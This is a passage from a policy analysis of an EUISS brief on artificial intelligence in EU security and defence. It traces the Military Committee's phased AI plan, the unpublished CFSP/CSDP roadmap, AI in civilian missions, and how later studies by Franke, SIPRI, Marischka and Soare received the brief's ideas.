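The EU's institutions do not fully agree on what the rules should be. The European Parliament wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Military Committee accepts that people must keep control, especially in targeting, and supports controls on such weapons. But it warns that banning military AI systems too early could stop EU forces from developing defences against Russian or Chinese ones. It wants a full legal, strategic and operational assessment before any ban, and international rules that leave room for "operational freedom". The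 brief's phrase "multilateral responses" gives little guidance, partly because it could describe either position.

### The military advice and the missing roadmap

The closest official answer to the brief's question is the Military Committee's advice, which member states agreed on 19 May 2025. The committee calls AI a "strategic asset" that is already changing military operations, citing the war in Ukraine. It proposes to introduce AI in three phases:

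1. Analyse the threats, decide which pilot projects to run and standardise data.
2. Launch or support flagship projects under PESCO and the EDF, update military concepts for AI and work with international partners.
3. Integrate AI across CSDP missions and operations, review the EU's whole military posture and update legal and procurement rules.

Most of the brief's proposals for detection, preparation and protection would belong in the third and last phase. The order is sensible, since an operation cannot combine data from several countries' sensors if each records it differently. But the committee leaves the dates to the EEAS, so almost seven years after the brief, the plan still had no timetable for the brief's main idea.

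The committee is also stricter about the role of people than Fiott and Lindstrom were. It says that AI can support human judgement in targeting but cannot replace it, and that a person must validate estimates such as the expected harm to civilians from a strike. Fiott and Lindstrom suggested that software might forecast casualties in the planning of whole missions, but a planner would have at least as much reason to check those forecasts. It is hard to judge how the committee would apply its principles, because the public version of the EEAS document leaves out the detailed annex.

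The advice was meant to contribute to a wider EEAS roadmap for AI in foreign, security and defence policy. The Political and Security Committee had discussed the subject on 19 February 2025 and asked for concrete next steps. In April, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU 'roadmap' on AI in foreign policy, defense to underpin proactive approach* that, according to a leaked presentation, the roadmap would cover threats from AI, new capabilities, global rules and work with partners such as NATO.

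The later stages are known mainly from the titles and dates of restricted documents. The Austrian Parliament's *Implementation roadmap for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Common Foreign and Security Policy* (2025) lists a presentation by the EEAS to the Council's working party on cyber issues on 13 June. The EEAS presented a revised version to the same group on 18 September, and a Council document titled "Implementation Roadmap for AI in CFSP and CSDP" followed on 14 October. The roadmap therefore reached the Council and was revised at least once, but these entries do not show what it contains or whether governments approved it.

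The June 2026 progress report does not mention the roadmap, although it would have been a natural place to announce the result. It names AI only as part of "cyber, AI and electronic warfare", one of nine priority areas for military capabilities. The EEAS reports progress on several things that Fiott and Lindstrom hoped AI would improve. Atalanta protected 23 merchant ships carrying food and aid over the year, and every CSDP mission and operation now has some means of detecting foreign information manipulation. Member states are also preparing to buy loitering munitions together. The EEAS does not say whether any of this involves AI.

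### Civilian missions

Even less information is available on the civilian side of the CSDP. In April 2026, Levantino and Stroppa found that dedicated research on AI in civilian missions was still limited. In a 2023 agreement on these missions, the EU had planned a strategy on emerging technologies, including AI, for 2026. When Levantino and Stroppa finished their paper, they knew of no public EU document with specific guidance on using AI in civilian missions.

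Their study is exploratory and reports no trial in an EU mission. Many of its examples come from disaster relief and the United Nations, such as a UN platform that matches staff to postings by their skills, languages and availability. Fiott and Lindstrom had proposed similar help with allocating a mission's resources, so that proposal has a working example outside the EU.

The study also points to a problem with the EU's database of lessons from past missions. AI could search it for recurring mistakes, but missions contribute to it unevenly and report successes more than failures. Software that learned from these records could make past missions look better than they were.

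Levantino and Stroppa recommend that the EU start with small pilots it can document and reverse, in areas such as translation, training scenarios and the management of non-sensitive information. Each pilot would need clear success criteria set in advance. These uses are more modest than ranking policy options or predicting crises, and a mission could stop using a poor translation tool without much harm.

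## How was the brief received, and how did later EUISS work take up its ideas?

Only one of seven works from 2019 and 2020 on AI and European defence refers to the brief. *Artificial security and defence intelligence of the European Union*, published in January 2019 on the Catalan government's security blog, Notes de Seguretat, is a short summary that follows the brief's three groups of detection, preparation and protection. It criticises none of the proposals and leaves out loitering munitions, facial recognition and the defence industry. It also changes the meaning of Fiott and Lindstrom's claim that AI could gather data over large areas without extra staff, describing AI instead as replacing technical staff sent to distant countries. The summary raises the question of whether AI helps or hinders decisions made under stress, whereas the brief mentions stress only as one of the reasons that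 supporters give for using AI.

The other six works cover similar ground without citing the brief:

- The EUISS published reports on two conferences it held in 2019. Neither report names the brief, although the first has "strategic enabler" in its title.
- Franke (2019), in *Not Smart Enough*, a paper for the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), does not mention it either.
- Simona Soare's March 2020 brief for the EUISS, on the Pentagon's AI strategy, has 37 notes. One is to Franke and none is to Fiott and Lindstrom.
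- Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues, in *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also cite Franke but not the brief.
- Marischka, in *Artificial Intelligence in European Defence* (2020), cites two other EUISS briefs, one of them by Fiott, but not this one.

Franke's wording is nonetheless very close to the brief's. Both texts warn against seeing AI as a stand-alone capability, call it "more accurate" to speak of AI-enabled systems, and give cyber defence as an example. Franke may have read the brief, but the idea of AI as an enabler was already common, so the two may share a source.

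Seven works are a small sample, and other articles or official papers may cite the brief. The EUISS also writes largely for officials, who can use a paper without citing it. Still, two of these works cite Franke and neither cites Fiott and Lindstrom, perhaps partly because Franke makes a pointed claim about named governments that other writers can support or dispute, while the brief mostly lists possibilities.

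### Does Europe think too little about military AI?

By late 2019 at least eight EU members had published national AI strategies, but only France's dealt with defence in any detail. The French defence ministry planned to invest €100 million a year in AI research, and in September 2019 France became the first European state to publish a strategy for military AI.

Germany's 47-page national strategy had one sentence on security and defence, which left military research to the defence ministry. In public, the German government seemed comfortable discussing only the control of autonomous weapons. When an army unit published its own paper on AI in October 2019, one of its authors told Franke that the ministry was not particularly pleased. The United Kingdom, then still an EU member, had many military AI projects but no overall strategy.

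Franke feared that these differences would damage joint projects such as the Future Combat Air System, a fighter aircraft planned by France, Germany and Spain. If France wanted a more autonomous aircraft than Germany would accept, the project could stall. Franke wanted the Commission to draft a coordinating strategy for military AI, with suggestions for joint work and red lines on autonomous weapons, and to ask each member state to respond.

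The brief is a partial exception to Franke's complaint, because it covers Europe and uses of AI other than "killer robots". Franke also writes that the EU had "more or less ignored" the defence side of AI until Finland raised it during its Council presidency in the second half of 2019. This is a fairer description of the member states' governments than of the EU's agencies, where it is too strong because the EDA had put AI in its capability priorities in June 2018.

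Franke also noticed that France and Germany might want different things from AI in defence, a problem that Fiott and Lindstrom missed. Fiott and Lindstrom argue that governments had understood the importance of AI, and cite as evidence France's plan to invest €1.5 billion in AI research by 2022, Germany's preparations for a national strategy and the two countries' intention to work together.

Franke also distinguishes between uses of AI that make existing work faster or cheaper and those that give armed forces new capabilities. Only the latter are ground-breaking, and the clearest examples are swarms and autonomous vehicles. By this test, most of the brief's proposals would mainly improve efficiency. Fiott and Lindstrom mention swarms, but mostly as a way to see what is happening in crowded cities. Franke's distinction would have helped them explain which uses of AI amount to the "paradigm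 shift" they describe.

### Could the EU lead on responsible use?

Boulanin and colleagues wrote their report with funding from the German foreign ministry during Germany's Council presidency. They conclude that the EU would benefit from common principles for military AI, though agreeing on them would be hard because governments guard their control over defence. They warn that without a European position, the United States and China could shape how European armed forces think about AI. Competition between the two could also put pressure on Europe's commitment to human control.

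They propose separate expert discussions on law, ethics and safety. The legal discussion would start from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The SIPRI researchers could confirm a formal review process in only 11 of the 27 member states, and only five had published detailed information about theirs. Machine learning makes such reviews harder because a software update may change a weapon enough to require a new review, and a system that keeps learning in use may no longer behave as it did when the reviewers approved it.

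The member states already agreed that people should keep control of weapons, but they had not agreed on what this requires in practice. Boulanin and colleagues want the ethical discussion to include logistics, mission planning and recruitment. On safety, they point out that a biased surveillance system could lead a commander to choose the wrong target, so even an unarmed system can contribute to an unlawful attack.

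This is a problem for the brief, which presents surveillance mostly as a harmless aid to detection. Fiott and Lindstrom recognise the ethical problems of identifying and targeting people, but do not suggest how to check a system before using it on a mission. They note that EU-funded defence research undergoes an ethical, legal and societal review, but do not mention the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons, which would apply to their example of loitering munitions.

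Boulanin and colleagues make more specific proposals for European cooperation. Governments could share their experience of legal reviews, and national experts could work out how far the Commission's guidelines for trustworthy civilian AI apply to armed forces. Member states could also publish their military AI policies. According to the EDA, only three had a military AI strategy at the time, and only the French one was public.

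These proposals depend on governments that have often preferred to handle such matters themselves. According to the SIPRI report, Parliament's 2018 resolution had little effect on how member states negotiated over autonomous weapons at the United Nations. A common European position might have more influence there than a few national ones, but it would not bind the United States or China.

### Is EU funding driving a dangerous arms build-up?

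The harshest view of EU policy is in a study published in November 2020 by Özlem Alev Demirel, a member of the European Parliament's Left group. Demirel writes in the introduction that EU armament driven by digitalisation and AI "poses a threat to the populations of Europe". Demirel expects a gradual loss of control, and would rather the EU spent the money on health and care and focused on regulating autonomous weapons, cyber warfare and propaganda.

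Marischka, who wrote the study itself, traces the funding back to a €1.4 million pilot project in 2016, which paid for work on swarms of sensors, on mapping the inside of buildings for urban combat and on drones in civil airspace. For 2019 and 2020 the EU had €500 million for developing defence equipment, of which €100 million went to a large European drone. Marischka argues that crisis management cannot justify equipment on this scale and that the EU's real aim is to compete militarily with the United States and China.

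Marischka also doubts that human approval will remain a serious check. Armed forces want to link sensors directly to weapons so they can strike within moments of finding a target. A person may still have to approve the strike, but has less time to question the software's recommendation.

Fiott and Lindstrom recommend much of what Marischka criticises. They want closer ties with civilian firms and research institutes, while Marischka objects that companies can quickly adapt publicly funded civilian research for military customers. Fiott and Lindstrom end by asking whether the EU can risk missing the "AI revolution". Marischka thinks industry and venture capitalists encourage this fear to attract public money. Nothing in the brief answers this criticism, because it does not estimate what its proposals would cost or compare them with other ways of making Europe safer.

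Marischka also quotes Fiott's June 2018 paper on capability development, in which Fiott explained that EU military planners now had to consider protecting the Union and its citizens. Earlier plans had focused mainly on missions abroad. The AI brief, published five months later, still deals mainly with missions abroad. A reader of the brief could underestimate the severity of the wars for which governments were buying equipment.

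Some of Marischka's figures weaken the argument that AI was driving the build-up. In 2020 the EU's call for AI-supported defence technologies offered €5.7 million, compared with just over €20 million each for underwater robots, space surveillance and maritime surveillance. AI also played a part in most of the larger projects, so total spending on it was higher, but most of the money did not go to AI itself.

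The study also treats hostility towards Russia largely as a pretext for rearming. That view became much harder to defend after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In Clapp's assessment, the war has demonstrated AI's critical role in intelligence, autonomous systems and cyber operations. It does not refute Marischka's point about human approval, which becomes more pressing as weapons get faster.

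None of the projects that Marischka's study examined was clearly meant to collect large amounts of data from exercises, CSDP missions or combat. Software that predicts crises or spots unusual behaviour at sea has to be trained on such data. The EU was paying for drones and sensors, but apparently not for collecting the data that several of the brief's proposals would require.

Parts of these criticisms later appeared together in Csernatoni's *Weaponizing Innovation* (2023). Like Franke, Csernatoni finds that the EU lacks a strategic vision for military AI, and warns that its projects risk becoming fragmented. Csernatoni also shares some of Marischka's unease, arguing that a military approach to innovation may not fit the EU's promotion of trustworthy and "human-centric" AI.

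### The 2019 conferences

On 12 June 2019, seven months after the brief, the EUISS held a conference in Brussels with the defence ministries of Estonia and Finland and the two countries' representations to the EU. The title question, "Artificial Intelligence: what kind of strategic enabler for EU security and defence?", started from the brief's main term, "enabler". About 70 people attended, and according to the EUISS the speakers came from NATO, the EDA, the Satellite Centre and the Political and Security Committee, among others.

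The EUISS report on the day repeats several of the brief's themes. AI could improve surveillance, cyber defence and logistics, and the "killer robots" label hid the fact that EU bodies and member states already used it against piracy and in search and rescue. The participants also raised practical problems to which Fiott and Lindstrom had given little space:

- Defence ministries did not necessarily have the skills to use AI. It could make up for a shortage of soldiers, but young engineers and computer scientists mostly preferred civilian jobs.
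- EU members and NATO allies had different approaches to AI and were at different stages, which could make it harder for their forces to work together.
- Developers outside Europe might not build in the same ethical safeguards, so someone needed to study the effects of importing their systems.

Panellists also wanted people to remain "in the loop" to ensure responsible use and accountability, which is a better reason for human control than the immaturity of the technology. This departs from the brief without explicitly correcting it, and the conference report records what participants said rather than the institute's own position.

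The second conference, on 14 November 2019, was about cooperation with NATO, which the brief had covered in one sentence. The EUISS organised it with the Finnish Council presidency. The EUISS's *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals for a joint framework for managing and sharing data, with data labelling as a first step. If two armies label the same vehicle differently in their images, they cannot easily train one algorithm on both sets of images.

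Participants discussed certification because some countries would inevitably have better AI than others. They suggested common procedures for evaluating systems, so that a country with little AI of its own could trust an ally's. They also wanted standard interfaces, and designs that combined shared components with others that each country kept to itself.

Another proposal was an "AI Centre of Excellence". The EU and NATO already had a model in the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, which deals with threats such as disinformation and cyber-attacks. Some participants thought AI needed no special effort because it would become part of EU-NATO cooperation anyway. Participants also disagreed about how to weigh ethics against strategy, given that other powers largely ignored the ethics. They agreed to explore how existing international law applied to autonomous weapons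 before considering new rules.

### Soare and the transatlantic divide

In March 2020 the institute published Soare's analysis of the US Department of Defense's 2019 AI strategy and what it meant for Europe. The 2018 brief's term "strategic enabler" appears again, but here it describes AI's role in American plans to connect sensors, cloud computing and commanders across every domain of warfare. Soare hardly mentions EU missions, the main subject of the 2018 brief.

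Soare's main worry is a "digital divide" across the Atlantic. American forces would adopt AI faster and exchange more data between machines, while many allies had older equipment that produced data in different formats. A few allies would keep up. The rest would settle for simpler systems or specialise in a niche, and would depend on the leading countries for information. Allies who had different information about a crisis would find it harder to decide quickly together, and the United States would have more reason to act alone.

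AI could also give the United States less reason to keep large units in Europe if it made small ones easier to defend and supply. Soare doubts that automated warehouses full of American equipment would reassure allies as much as American soldiers do.

There was a divide within Europe as well. Soare writes that seven of the 27 member states accounted for 90% of European research and development on defence AI, but gives no source for the figure. It is plausible, since Clapp later found that two countries made up over 80% of the EU's spending on defence research and technology. The 2018 brief presents the EU as a leader in AI research based on a total for all 28 members, but that total doesn't show that many of them did little military work on AI.

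Soare also criticises PESCO, arguing that starting projects achieves little if nobody has to finish them. Few PESCO projects focused on AI, and those that did had no delivery deadlines, while comparable American programmes ran for less than two years. Marischka reports a similar finding by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, that most PESCO projects lacked clear timelines and commitments from national budgets.

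The comparison with the United States probably exaggerates the gap. Elsewhere in the paper, Soare calls the short American timelines misleading because they cover prototypes and limited trials, often with a single unit. Citing a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Soare also gives a forecast of five to 15 years before investments in military AI lead to products. A fair comparison would look at how long PESCO and the Pentagon each need to equip several armies.

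Soare cites an estimate that digitally modernising Europe's armed forces would cost $30 billion to $50 billion a year for a decade, more than EU members spent each year on all defence research and development. In Soare's view, Europe had one advantage in catching up. It had less old software to replace and more equipment still in development, so it could build AI in from the start.

Soare concludes that Europeans need a funded strategy for military innovation, and that they and the Americans need common standards and ethical rules for AI. The 2018 brief described AI as a possible source of strategic autonomy. Soare does not reject autonomy, but thinks cooperation with the United States remains necessary. Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and EU security*, raise a related doubt about autonomy. They argue that the EU has sought control over foreign technology companies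 mainly through regulation, which reveals little about whether it can develop such technology itself.

### Fiott's later work

Fiott returned to the subject the same month in *Digitalising Defence* (2020), which covers digital technologies more broadly, including quantum computing and cloud services. Like the 2018 brief, it begins by trying to clarify its terms, and Fiott admits that people may be "intellectually ill-equipped" to understand everything that digitalisation involves. Fiott still expects technology to make armed forces more ready and effective, but puts more weight on funding, arguing that the EU's next long-term budget would test how serious governments were and that low national spending on defence research was already eroding Europe's digital power.

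The lack of data that had led Fiott and Lindstrom to count journal articles in 2018 was also still a problem. Fiott found that Europe had no clear statistics on how digital its armed forces were, which would make it hard to tell whether new investment was working.

Fiott also spoke about AI at a webinar organised by the EU Military Staff and the Sofia Security Forum, alongside the EDA's research director and NATO's chief scientist. According to the EUISS, Fiott first addressed the hype around new defence technologies, then discussed what AI could do in the near and medium term.
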